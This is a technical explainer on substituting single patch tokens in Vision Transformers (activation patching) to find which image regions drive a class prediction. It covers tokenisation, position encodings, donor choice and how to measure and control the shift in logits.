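# Substituting single patch tokens to find which image regions drive a Vision Transformer's class prediction

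## How a Vision Transformer turns image patches into a class prediction

A Vision Transformer is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into small squares, turning each square into a vector, mixing those vectors over a series of layers, and predicting a class from the result. Given a photograph of a cat on a sofa, it might return "tabby cat". A user may want to know which parts of the photograph produced that answer. The cat's striped flank and ears are obvious candidates, but the sofa could matter too, since pet cats are often photographed on sofas.

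One way to test which image regions drive a prediction is to run the network partway, replace the vector for one patch with the vector for a patch from another picture (a dog's muzzle, say), run the remaining layers, and see how far the prediction moves from "tabby cat" towards a dog breed. What the substitution reveals depends on what the vectors contain at the point of the swap and how the network uses them to predict a class.

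### From pixels to tokens

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced the Vision Transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). They took the transformer, which other researchers had built for text, and gave it image patches instead of words. Their ViT-B/16 model is the "Base" size with 16×16-pixel patches, and it is a convenient example because much later work uses it.

A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels divides into a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch has 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 768 numbers. The network lists these numbers in a fixed order as a vector $x_i$ for patch $i$, then multiplies the vector by a learned matrix $E$, which is the same for every patch. The product is the initial patch token. In this model it also has 768 numbers, but the two lengths don't have to match, and in ViT-Large the token has 1,024. Later layers repeatedly change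 the token's values, but not its length or its place in the grid.

Nothing in $E x_i$ records where in the photograph the patch was. The network therefore adds a position embedding $p_i$, a learned vector for each of the 196 places:

$$z_i^0 = E x_i + p_i$$

The superscript counts the layers the token has passed through, which is none so far. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that position had a modest effect on accuracy. They tested a ViT-B/16 without position embeddings, which leaves the patches unordered, on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A linear classifier trained on five labelled examples per class reached 61.4% accuracy, against 64.2% with the usual position embedding. Still, the token's vector now combines content and position, so moving a token to a different place in the grid also moves a trace of its old position.

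Before the first layer, the model adds one more vector to the sequence, called the class token and usually abbreviated [CLS], which brings the total to 197 tokens. The class token doesn't correspond to any patch. It starts out as the same learned vector for every image and is used to collect information from the whole picture. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, point out that most Vision Transformers apply exactly the same operations to the class token as to the patch tokens, despite its different role.

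The 197 tokens then pass through 12 blocks. A block consists of an attention step, in which tokens exchange information, and a small feed-forward network (an MLP), which processes each token on its own. Leaving out the normalisation that precedes each step, block $\ell$ computes

$$\tilde z_i = z_i^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attention}_i(z^{\ell-1}), \qquad z_i^{\ell} = \tilde z_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde z_i)$$

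The plus signs mean that both steps add to the token instead of replacing it. The vector at each position therefore equals the original embedding plus everything the blocks so far have added there, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains for transformers in general. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and every position has its own. Overwriting a patch token after block 6, for example, replaces the entire sum built up at that position with another, and blocks 7 to 12 then add to the new one.

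### How tokens come to hold information from other patches

If the blocks contained only the MLP, each patch token would depend on its own patch and nothing else, and locating the evidence for "tabby cat" would be easy. Attention is what complicates matters. From every token the network computes three shorter vectors by multiplying with learned matrices: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching*, write the resulting update for token $i$ as a weighted sum of value vectors:

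$$a_i = \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, 64 in ViT-B/16, and the sums run over all 197 tokens. The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is large when the query of token $i$ aligns with the key of token $j$. For each $i$, the weights are positive and add up to one. Each block of ViT-B/16 has 12 attention heads that do this computation in parallel, each with its own matrices. The network concatenates their results, multiplies by one more matrix to mix them, and adds the product to the residual stream.

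Suppose a patch right next to the cat shows only sofa, and in some head of the first block its token gives a weight of 0.3 to the token of the cat's ear. That head's result for the sofa position then includes 0.3 times the ear's value vector, so the sofa token now carries some information about the ear. In the second block, a third token, perhaps from the far corner of the image, may give weight to the sofa token and so receive information about the ear without having given any weight to the ear itself. Information can keep spreading this way through all twelve blocks. Distant patches can also exchange information directly in the early blocks, since Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers already spread their weight over most of the image, while others there stay local.

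In *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, Murphy (2026) trained a small Vision Transformer without its attention steps, so that each patch contributed to the prediction independently. It still reached 69.2% accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 78.2% for the same network with ordinary attention. Much of the evidence for a class therefore seems to be in single patches. But without attention, the predictions from different patches in one image often pointed to the equivalent of more than 50 different classes. With attention they were much closer to agreement, which means that tokens had taken on content from elsewhere in the image.

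By the end of a Vision Transformer, a patch token's position can be a misleading guide to the information it holds. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) measured how closely each final patch token in a ViT-B/16 resembled the class token, which summarizes the whole image. On ImageNet, the closest matches were mostly background patches. Masking those patches in the input image, more than half of all patches in some runs, did not reduce accuracy and even raised it slightly, while masking the patches with the lowest resemblance made accuracy collapse. Shi and colleagues conclude that information about the object spreads into background tokens. Resemblance to the class token is only an indirect sign of this, but *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) provides more direct evidence. A single patch token from the end of the network was enough to classify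 75.75% of validation images correctly, on average over patches, including many that contain no part of the object.

### From tokens to a class

After the last block the network has 197 vectors and needs one answer. In the original design the classification head takes the class token alone and ignores the patch tokens. The head is a linear layer: it multiplies the (normalised) class token by a matrix with one row per class, which for ImageNet gives 1,000 scores. These scores are the logits. The softmax function then turns the logits $s_c$ into probabilities that add up to one:

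$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{s_{c'}}}$$

With only three classes and invented logits of 5 for tabby, 3 for Egyptian cat and 1 for Border collie, the probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Each probability depends on all the logits, so if the tabby logit drops from 5 to 3 and the other two don't change, the Border collie probability rises from 1.6% to 6.3%.

Many networks have no class token and instead give the classification head the average of the 196 patch tokens. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tried this too. Their first attempt performed very poorly, which they attributed to an unsuitable learning rate. After they corrected it, the average worked about as well as the class token. Some current models use both. *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token* (2026) describes a readout that concatenates the class token and the patch average into one longer vector. SigLIP 2, an image encoder,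 has no class token, so the readout uses the output of a separate attention layer that pools the patch tokens instead.

The choice between reading the prediction from the class token and reading it from the average of the patch tokens hardly affects accuracy, but it matters for substitution. With a class-token readout, a patch token can influence the prediction only if attention in the remaining blocks carries its content to the class token, directly or through other tokens. Overwriting a patch token after the last block therefore changes nothing. With an average, the same overwrite does change the prediction, because every patch token enters the readout directly with a weight of 1/196. The readout used in training also affects what the tokens contain. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) compared networks trained with each readout and found that, in the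 higher layers, patch tokens corresponded less clearly to their own places in the image when training had used the average. A null result or a sharp map of important patches from one kind of network may therefore not carry over to the other.

### Changing a token to test its influence

Substitution is a special case of activation patching, where "patching" means mending and is unrelated to image patches. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, a donor and a recipient, and stores its internal states. The researcher then runs the recipient again, replacing selected states with the donor's and letting the network compute everything downstream as usual. If the output moves towards the donor's output, the replaced states had a causal influence on it. These states can be of any kind, such as the output of an attention head or an entire block; in patch substitution they are patch tokens. *Inference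 Dynamics* (2026) relates the technique to interchange interventions, which test whether a network implements a higher-level causal model. Activation patching uses much the same operation but does not require a complete causal model beforehand. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, demonstrate the technique on a Vision Transformer that they trained to count simple shapes. One image contained a square and a rectangle, the other only the square. They copied the square's token at a middle layer from the two-shape run into the one-shape run, and the network's count went from 1 to 2. The square looks the same in both images, so its token must have contained information about the rest of the scene.

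An older and simpler test is to black out a region of the photograph and measure how far the tabby probability falls. Izadi and colleagues give two reasons to distrust it. First, a photograph with a black square in it is unlike the images the network was trained on, so part of the fall may only reflect the odd input. Second, where several patches show similar evidence, blacking out any one of them may do almost nothing, which makes all of them look unimportant. Substituting one token at a time has this second problem too, and although a donor token comes from a real image, it may not fit its new surroundings in a way that any ordinary image would. The greater difference is that blacking out only removes content, while substitution also adds content from a rival class. If blacking out a region lowers the tabby logit, the other classes gain probability through the softmax whether or not the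 region had anything to do with them, as Border collie did in the example above. Replacing a token from the cat's face with one from a collie's muzzle can also raise the collie logit directly. The researcher can then ask why the network predicted "tabby cat" and not "Border collie", whereas blacking out can address only why it predicted "tabby cat" at all. The answer holds only for the rival tested, since the same patch of the cat's face might matter a great deal against a collie and very little against an Egyptian cat.

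## How one patch token is replaced by another

A substitution involves a recipient image $R$, a donor image $D$, a layer $\ell$, a position $i$ in the recipient and a position $j$ in the donor. Let the recipient be the photograph of the cat on the sofa and the donor a photograph of a Border collie. Suppose a researcher wants to put the token for a patch of the collie's muzzle in place of the token for a patch of the cat's face. In a ViT-B/16, the procedure is:

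1. Run the network on $D$ and store its tokens after block $\ell$.
2. Run the network on $R$ and record the logits as a baseline.
3. Run the network on $R$ again, stop after block $\ell$, and overwrite the token at position $i$, so that $\tilde z_i^{\ell} = z_j^{\ell}(D)$. The class token and the other 195 patch tokens keep their values.
4. Run the remaining blocks and the classification head on the altered set of tokens.
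5. Compare the new logits with the baseline.

Setting $\ell = 0$ means overwriting a token before it enters the first block.

Huang and Chang followed this scheme with their shape-counting network, and always took the donor token from the same layer as the token it replaced. Token vectors from different layers can differ a lot, even in length. Song and Zhong (2023) found in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* that the average length of token vectors in the language model GPT-2 grows more than 100-fold over the layers. If a researcher mixed layers, a large shift in the prediction might only reflect this difference in length.

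The researcher repeats steps 3 and 4 for each new layer or position, but can start from the stored recipient tokens instead of the pixels. Trying one donor patch at all 196 positions, at the input and after each of the first 11 blocks, takes 2,352 such runs. In *Attribution Patching*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda describes a shortcut that uses gradients to estimate many substitutions at once, with two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda reports that the estimate is decent for small components, such as the output of one attention head, but bad for the whole residual stream at a position. Patch substitution overwrites that whole stream, so the full runs are hard to avoid. They are easy to program with the open-source toolkit that Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) released in *Prisma*, which can store and change the internal states of more than 75 vision and video transformers.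 Huang and Chang built their experiments on an adapted version of it.

### Pixels, input tokens and later tokens

The earliest place to intervene is the photograph itself, by pasting the 16×16 square of muzzle over the square of cat's face and running the network on the composite. If the square lines up with the patch grid, this is mathematically the same as replacing $E x_i$ with $E x_j$ at the input, because a patch's embedding depends only on its own pixels. If it doesn't line up, it changes up to four patches. Huang and Chang avoided this problem by drawing their shapes on the grid, so that every patch was either completely black or completely empty. Objects in photographs rarely fit the grid this way, so a "muzzle patch" will often include some grass.

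*SIVA-RL* (2026) uses pixel swaps for a different purpose, to create altered images for training models that handle both images and text. It picks some cells of an image at random and fills each one with a copy of another cell from the same image. The copied cell must be at least a minimum distance away, which rules out adjacent cells. The same rule is sensible for patch substitution, because neighbouring patches often look alike and swapping them would test very little.

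After a swap at the input, every block processes the muzzle in its new surroundings. A donor token swapped in after block 6 has already been through six attention steps in the collie photograph, so it may contain information about the dog's ears and body as well as the muzzle. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a state taken from a late layer of a language model already reflects everything the earlier layers computed on the donor input. If swapping in such a state changes the output, the information responsible may have come from another part of the donor input.

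The recipient's other tokens have already had six attention steps to pick up information about the cat's face, and overwriting position $i$ removes none of it. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a related experiment on models that answer questions about pictures. The researchers swapped tokens between images of two coloured squares, aiming to reverse which square the model treated as the left one. In one version they swapped only the squares' tokens, and in the other they also swapped the strips of background around them. They concluded that information about the squares' order was distributed across the background tokens as well as the squares. A classifier may spread information about an ear or a muzzle differently from information about spatial order. Still, a late substitution can leave much of the information about the original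 object in place, even when it replaces every token on the object.

Swapping a patch token at the input tests what the network would predict if the patch showed something else, whereas swapping it after block 6 tests how the remaining blocks use the vector at that position, given what the other tokens already contain.

### Overwriting once or holding the token

Step 3 overwrites the token only once. In the next block, attention adds information from the surrounding cat tokens to the muzzle token, and after a few blocks, position $i$ may again contain a fair amount of information about the cat. Because blocks add to the residual stream, the muzzle's contribution stays in the sum unless some block writes a vector that cancels it, but the token as a whole can still become more like the original. A small effect after a single overwrite therefore has at least two possible explanations. The patch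 may not matter much, or the other tokens may have compensated for the change.

To prevent this, the researcher can hold the token, which means overwriting position $i$ again after every block with the donor's token from that same block:

$$\tilde z_i^{m} = z_j^{m}(D) \quad \text{for } m = \ell, \ell+1, \dots, \ell'$$

The position now takes exactly the values it had in the donor run, and no information from the recipient run can enter it until after block $\ell'$. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, replaced tokens after every block this way to test whether the network relies on a token's values throughout the layers, which changing only its final value wouldn't reveal.

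In some architectures, a single overwrite can also fail because the model adds image features at more than one layer. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) reports experiments on models that answer questions about video. The researchers shuffled the frames, then tried to restore the model's original behaviour by copying in tokens from the unshuffled run, either at the first layer only or across more layers, up to all of them. One of the models, Qwen3-VL, adds image features to the visual tokens again in each of its first three layers, so overwriting the tokens as they enter the first layer does not stop shuffled features from being added later. An ordinary Vision Transformer classifier receives the image only once, so the old content can return only through attention.

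Holding a token has drawbacks too. The surrounding cat patches can't influence the muzzle token, so the combination of a token computed entirely among dog patches with 195 tokens from the cat image becomes more unusual with each block. The result also can't be attributed to a single layer. A single overwrite after block 6 measures what the token contributes from that point on, while holding the token from block 6 to block 11 measures the combined effect of six overwrites. Single overwrites therefore seem the better default for comparing layers. Holding is most useful as a follow-up, when a single overwrite has little effect and the researcher suspects that the other tokens have compensated.

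### Choosing the donor

The choice of donor determines what the experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". States from a run on "The Louvre is in" help locate where a language model handles the landmark, while states from an Italian version of the same prompt help locate where it represents the language. For images, a patch from a collie's muzzle tests whether the original patch helps the network choose between this cat and a collie. A patch from another tabby's face keeps the class the same, so it tests whether the network depends on details of this particular cat. Such donors are also useful as controls because they give some idea of how much disturbance the swap itself causes.

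To vary the object, a researcher needs a pair of images that differ in little else. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) pairs a photograph of a puppy with one of a goat, instead of following the older practice of adding random noise to one image. That study overwrote the state of an answer word in the text, but the reason for using a rival object also applies to patch tokens. Noise damages everything in the picture, including the grass and the lighting, so a researcher could learn little about the object from the result.

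At the input, background donors remove evidence without adding any for a rival class. They are riskier in later layers because information about the object spreads into background tokens, as Shi and colleagues found. After several blocks, a sofa token from the cat photograph may itself contain evidence for "tabby cat", so writing it over the cat's face could put back part of what the substitution was supposed to remove. A token from an empty sofa in another photograph is safer. A donor from the same image matches the recipient's lighting and style, but by the later layers its token also contains information from the rest of that scene.

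A "blank" donor can be a vector of zeros, the average token over many images, or the token that the network computes for a plain grey picture. Researchers can also use a blank image as the recipient, which lets them score every patch in a photograph. Published work isn't always clear about which kind of donor "activation patching" refers to. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes keeping the term for states taken from a run on another input, but notes that some authors also use it for ablations, such as setting a state to zero.

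Replacing a token with zeros can make its content seem more important than it is, as Parodi and colleagues' results show. They tested DINOv2 and DINOv3, Vision Transformers trained without class labels, in versions with four register tokens. Registers are extra learned tokens that, like the class token, belong to no patch. A linear classifier on the small DINOv3 model reached 62.0% accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy fell to 25.4% when they set the registers to zero after every block, but it stayed at 62.0% with registers from other images and was 62.1% with average registers. Accuracy therefore depended on having plausible vectors in those positions, but hardly on which image they came from.

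The same substitution had the opposite outcome for the class token. Replacing it with its average reduced accuracy to 0.1%, the same as replacing it with zeros, so its content was specific to the image. Patch tokens appear less fragile than registers, since setting four random patch tokens to zero reduced accuracy by at most one percentage point in the small models and 2.3 in the larger ones. But these are averages over many images and random positions, so a researcher can't assume that a zero vector is harmless for a patch in the middle of the cat's face in a single photograph. A real token from another image is the more defensible choice.

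### Putting evidence in and taking it out

A researcher can insert evidence for a class into an image that lacks it, or overwrite that evidence in an image that has it. Huang and Chang did both with their two images of shapes. When they inserted the rectangle's tokens into the image that showed only the square, the network's count rose from 1 to 2. When they overwrote the rectangle's tokens with those of the empty patches, the count fell from 2 to 1. Both changes occurred only when they swapped the tokens in early layers.

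The two directions agree in this example, but insertion tests whether the inserted token is sufficient to produce the answer in that setting, while removal tests whether the original token is necessary to keep it. Nanda considers sufficiency much stronger evidence than merely showing that a token matters, since few changes can create a specific new prediction but many kinds of damage can break an existing one.

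If either the cat's ear or its striped flank is enough for the network to predict "tabby cat", removing only one of them has no effect, but inserting either one into a picture of an empty sofa produces that prediction. If the network needs both, removing either from the cat photograph destroys the prediction, but inserting only one into the sofa picture does nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda describe these cases as an OR gate and an AND gate, and recommend insertion for finding the parts of an OR gate and removal for finding the parts of an AND gate. A researcher who doesn't know in advance how the patches combine has reason to try both methods.

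Replacing a cat's face with a collie's muzzle removes evidence for "cat" and adds evidence for "dog", and two further runs can help separate these effects. In one, the researcher replaces the cat's face with a patch of empty sofa, which only removes cat evidence. In the other, the researcher puts the muzzle on an unimportant patch of sofa and leaves the cat alone, which mostly adds dog evidence. The separation isn't perfect, since a muzzle on a sofa may affect the prediction less than a muzzle where a face should be. The second run also requires moving the muzzle to a different part of the picture, which creates another problem for most Vision Transformers.

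### Moving a token to a new position

Suppose the collie's muzzle is in row 5, column 9 of the patch grid, and the target patch in the cat photograph is in row 4, column 4. Counting along the rows, these are positions 65 and 46. In a network that adds learned position embeddings to its patches, copying the muzzle's input token puts

$$\tilde z_{46}^0 = E x_{65}(D) + p_{65}$$

into place 46. The vector now contains the position embedding of a patch further down and to the right, and the recipient has a second token with that same embedding at position 65. At the input there is an exact remedy, which is to exchange the content before the network adds the position vector:

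$$\tilde z_{46}^0 = E x_{65}(D) + p_{46} = z_{65}^0(D) - p_{65} + p_{46}$$

Pasting the pixels has the same result.

After even one block the remedy stops being exact. Attention weights depend on products of queries and keys that both contain position, and the MLP transforms content and position together. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Denoising Vision Transformers*, express the final patch tokens as an approximate sum of three terms:

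$$\mathrm{ViT}(x) \approx f(x) + g(E_{pos}) + h(x, E_{pos})$$

The first term depends only on image content, the second only on position, and the third on both together. If the third term were always zero, one could move a token to a new position by subtracting the old position term and adding the new one. Since it isn't, part of the muzzle token reflects "muzzle at row 5, column 9" and can't be separated into content and position.

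An approximate correction is possible using averages. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) adapts a method that Song and Zhong developed for language models. For each layer and position, the researchers average the token over many images, and treat the average's deviation from the overall mean as the position part. What remains of an individual token is its content part. They tested this on 5,000 ImageNet images, and a linear classifier could no longer tell from the content part where a patch had been. The corresponding correction for a moved token would be

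$$\tilde z_i^{\ell} = z_j^{\ell}(D) - \bar z_j^{\ell} + \bar z_i^{\ell}$$

where $\bar z_i^{\ell}$ is the average token at position $i$ after block $\ell$. The paper uses the decomposition to study attention and doesn't move tokens with it, so how well the correction would work in a substitution is an open question. One flaw is visible from the formula. Photographs tend to have sky at the top and ground at the bottom, so the averages include typical content as well as position, and the correction exchanges both.

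Avoiding the mismatch is often easier. The researcher can choose a donor photograph in which a muzzle already falls on the target patch, or shift the collie photograph by a whole number of patches before running it. Either way, the muzzle token has the right position from the start, though shifting changes the border of the donor image.

### How much a wrong position matters

Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026), in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, measured how long position information lasts in the tokens. They shuffled the content of the patches, so that it couldn't reveal position, and trained linear classifiers to identify a token's exact place among the 196. In a ViT-B trained on labelled images, accuracy was 100% after two blocks, 95.1% after four, 44.7% after six and 8.1% after eleven, where guessing would give 0.5%. In this network, a moved token therefore still carries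 its old position in the early and middle layers, but has mostly lost it by the end. Networks vary a lot, so a researcher can't assume that tokens in late layers have lost their position. After eleven blocks, accuracy was still 68.8% in a ViT-B trained without labels and 91.3% in one trained on labelled images with a different optimisation method.

Mannes and colleagues then tested whether the network uses this information to classify. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the tokens after the second block. This small auxiliary network rewrites each token as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Twenty of the 3,840 features tracked position. Most of these were active in a band one or two rows or columns wide, whatever the image showed, and together the bands covered the grid much like a coordinate system.

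Next they exchanged these 20 features between tokens and left the rest of each token unchanged, including whatever the autoencoder had failed to capture. The unaltered network classified 81.16% of 5,000 ImageNet images correctly. When each patch received the positional features of the same patch in another image, accuracy was 80.84%. When it received those of a different patch in the same image, accuracy fell to 56.04%. This larger drop occurred even though the features came from the right image, so the wrong position must have caused it. In one example, the second exchange changed the prediction from coffee pot to water jug with the pixels unchanged. Two other ViT-B models showed the same pattern, with gaps of 24.2 and 31.4 percentage points.

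Scrambling position information also reduced accuracy more than removing it. Accuracy was 61.52% with the 20 features set to zero, about 5 points higher than with them scrambled. Permuting the position embeddings at the input had a larger effect, reducing accuracy to 28.50%. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found only a small loss in a network without position embeddings, but they had trained theirs without them from the start. A network trained with position embeddings depends on them much more.

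Mannes and colleagues moved only positional features, and did so at every patch position at once, so applying their result to patch substitution is an inference. One token with a wrong position among 195 correct ones should do far less harm than 196 wrong ones, so the 25-point gap doesn't estimate the effect of moving a single token. The features also don't account for all the position information in a token, so moving a whole token would carry over more of the old position than this experiment did. The result does show that these classifiers use position to predict a class. If the prediction shifts after a researcher moves a muzzle token across the picture, some of the shift could come from the token's old position. Comparing the moved token with a muzzle token computed at the target position would show how much.

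In another experiment, which came somewhat closer to moving whole states, they shuffled an image's patches and then copied in the first block's full MLP output at every position from an ordinary run. This restored much of the normal pattern in which tokens of nearby patches resemble each other, with a score of 0.715, where 1 would mean that similarity matched closeness perfectly. Outputs from a different image scored about the same (0.732), but classification accuracy dropped from 48.3% to 0.6%. Outputs from the same image with their positions shuffled scored only 0.260. A state copied between runs evidently carries both its content and its position.

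### Rotary position encodings

Many newer Vision Transformers add no position vector. They use rotary position encodings, which rotate the queries and keys inside every attention step by angles that depend on the patch's row and column. If $\Theta_a$ is the rotation for place $a$, the attention score between places $a$ and $b$ is proportional to

$$(\Theta_a q_a) \cdot (\Theta_b k_b) = q_a \cdot (\Theta_{b-a}\, k_b)$$

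so it depends on the distance and direction between the two patches and not on where they are in the image. The network doesn't rotate the value vectors, so position affects how much information flows between tokens and not directly what that information is. An input token in such a network contains no position at all. If a researcher moves it to place 46, every block will apply the rotation for place 46, and no correction is necessary.

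In deeper layers, however, tokens in rotary networks also reveal their absolute position. Mannes and colleagues traced this to the image border, where patches have neighbours on only one side. After four blocks, a linear classifier could identify the row or column of border patches 95–100% of the time, compared with 14–56% for patches in the centre. In *INSID3*, Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in DINOv3, which uses rotary encodings. When they matched patches between two unrelated photographs, patches from the left side of one tended to match patches from the left side of the other, regardless of what the patches showed. They reduced the effect by running the network on pure noise, finding the main directions in which the resulting tokens varied, and removing those directions from real tokens. That is adequate for comparing images, but a substitution would also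 have to add the token's new position before the next block.

*What DINO saw* (Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues, 2026) found that position information declines with depth in DINOv2, which adds position embeddings at the input, and increases with depth in DINOv3, which uses rotary embeddings. A donor token from a late layer of a rotary network may therefore be harder to move to another position than one from an early layer. One would expect the opposite in a network where position information declines with depth.

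Rotary networks can partly repair a loss of position. Mannes and colleagues switched off all rotations in the first six blocks of four such models and then restored them. By the last block, 50–71% of the lost spatial structure had returned. When they removed the positional features from networks with added position embeddings, nothing comparable happened, because no later block adds position again. The recovery in rotary networks suggests that they could also partly correct a token moved in an early layer. But every token in the experiment had lost its position, and replacing a wrong position may be harder than filling in a missing one.

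## How the change in the prediction is measured

Once the muzzle token has gone through the remaining blocks, the researcher has two lists of logits, one from the unaltered cat photograph and one from the altered run. Let $s_c$ and $p_c$ be the logit and probability of class $c$ in the unaltered run, and $\tilde s_c$ and $\tilde p_c$ the same quantities after the substitution. Three measures of a shift from cat to dog are in common use, namely the change in probability, in logit and in logit difference:

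$$\Delta p_{dog} = \tilde p_{dog} - p_{dog}, \qquad \Delta s_{dog} = \tilde s_{dog} - s_{dog}$$

$$\Delta LD = (\tilde s_{dog} - \tilde s_{cat}) - (s_{dog} - s_{cat}) = \Delta s_{dog} - \Delta s_{cat}$$

These can give quite different impressions of the same substitution.

### Probability, logit and logit difference

If a classifier has three classes, with logits of 8 for cat, 5 for dog and 4 for fox, their probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. A substitution that adds 1 to the dog logit and changes nothing else raises the probability of dog to 11.7%, a gain of 7 percentage points. If the dog logit had started at 8, level with cat, the same substitution would have raised the probability from about 50% to 73%, a gain of 23 points. The donor token adds the same amount to the dog logit in both cases, and the second gain is larger only because the two classes were already close. *How to use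 and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda) gives a more extreme example, in which adding 2 to a logit raises a probability by either 1 or 40 points, depending on the starting point.

Now suppose the substitution lowers cat from 8 to 6 and leaves dog at 5, as might happen if it only removed an informative part of the cat's face. Dog's probability rises to 24.5%, more than in the first case, even though the new token added no evidence for dog. Fox's probability also rises, from 1.7% to 9.0%.

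The difference between the dog and cat logits solves the first problem, because it rises by 1 whenever the dog logit rises by 1, whatever its starting value. It doesn't solve the second, because it also rises by 2 when the cat logit falls by 2. Researchers should therefore report both logits beside the probabilities, so that readers can see which one changed.

A single logit isn't enough either, because logits have no fixed zero. Adding 1 to all three leaves every probability unchanged, so a rise in the dog logit means little if the cat and fox logits rose as well. Subtracting the mean of all the logits in each run removes any shift they share. ImageNet also has no "dog" class but more than a hundred dog breeds, and a muzzle may raise the logits of several breeds together. If the question is about dogs in general, the researcher can add up the breeds' probabilities. The logit for the group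 is $\log \sum_{c \in dogs} e^{s_c}$.

Probability also can't fall below zero. The dog class starts at 4.7%, so a token that counts against it can lower its probability by at most 4.7 points. Raising the dog logit by 2 adds 21.9 points, while reducing it by 2 lowers the probability by only 4.0.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, encountered this floor when they studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences in which John gives something to Mary. Earlier work had found two attention heads that lower the score of the correct name. In Zhang and Nanda's altered sentences, the correct name had an average probability of only 3%, so restoring one of these heads could lower that average by at most 3 percentage points. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. They detected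 only one of the two heads when they measured probability, but both when they measured logit difference. They recommend logit difference and generally advise against probability. They tested only language models of up to 6 billion parameters, but the floor comes from the softmax, which image classifiers also use.

Checking only whether the predicted class changes is even cruder. If the cat logit falls from 8 to 5.1 but cat is still the predicted class, the substitution appears to have had no effect.

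### The normalised effect

A shift of 1 in the logit difference may be large for one pair of photographs and small for another. To compare pairs, researchers divide the shift by the gap between the unaltered donor and recipient:

$$E = \frac{m_{substituted} - m_{recipient}}{m_{donor} - m_{recipient}}$$

$m$ can be any of the scores above. With the logit difference, the cat photograph scores 5 − 8 = −3. If the collie photograph has logits of 9 for dog and 4 for cat, it scores 9 − 4 = 5, and the gap between the two scores is 8. A substitution that raises the recipient's score from −3 to −2 then has a normalised effect of 1/8, or 0.125. An effect of 0 means the score did not change, and 1 means it reached the donor's score.

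Zhang and Nanda note that the value typically lies between 0 and 1, but the formula also allows values outside that range. The value is negative if the prediction moves away from the donor's class. This could happen if the "muzzle" patch is mostly striped shadow, or if the patch it replaced showed a dog lead on the sofa. The value exceeds 1 if the prediction for the altered recipient favours dog even more than the prediction for the donor photograph does. For example, if a collie photograph has a cat asleep in the background, copying only the dog's tokens omits the evidence against dog. Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, use the same formula and leave values outside the range unchanged. This is better because replacing negative values with 0 would turn random variation around zero into a small positive average.

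The ratio becomes unstable when donor and recipient score almost the same. If the collie photograph also showed a large cat and scored −2.9, the gap would be 0.1, and a small shift of 0.2 would give an effect of 2. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a study of how language models represent a conversation partner's expertise, uses scores from 0 to 1 and excludes every case in which the two baseline scores differ by less than 0.05, which removed 20.1% of the cases. When averaging over many pairs, a researcher can also divide the mean shift by the mean gap, so that a few tiny gaps don't dominate the result.

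Normalising doesn't show why the score changed. If a substitution disrupted the network so much that every class got the same logit, the logit difference would be 0. In the example, that is a shift of 3 out of 8, or a normalised effect of 0.375, without any evidence for dog. *How to use and interpret activation patching* warns of this kind of false positive. The unaltered run strongly favours one class, so almost any damage reduces that class's lead and looks like a shift towards the rival.

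### Controls for errors and disturbance

The simplest control is to replace a token with itself, which must leave the output unchanged. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026) reports an error of exactly zero for this check in language models. Any change in the output points to a mistake in the code, such as reading the token before a normalisation step and writing it back afterwards. The opposite check is to replace all 197 tokens, including the class token, with the donor's. The remaining blocks then receive the same input as in the donor run, so the logits must equal the donor's and the normalised effect must be 1.

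Both checks can miss a token that the code writes to the wrong position. This mistake is easy to make because the class token and any register tokens are in the same list as the patch tokens. To catch it, the researcher can replace one patch's content at the input and check that the result matches a run on the photograph with the same square pasted in.

Other controls use different donors to find out what caused the shift. Suppose a researcher overwrites the same token on the cat's face with four different donor tokens and gets these (invented) results:

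| Donor token | Cat logit | Dog logit | Dog minus cat | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered run) | 8.0 | 5.0 | −3.0 | – |
| Another tabby's face | 7.8 | 5.0 | −2.8 | 0.2 |
| Empty sofa | 6.8 | 5.1 | −1.7 | 1.3 |
| Teapot | 6.6 | 5.2 | −1.4 | 1.6 |
| Collie's muzzle | 6.5 | 5.9 | −0.6 | 2.4 |

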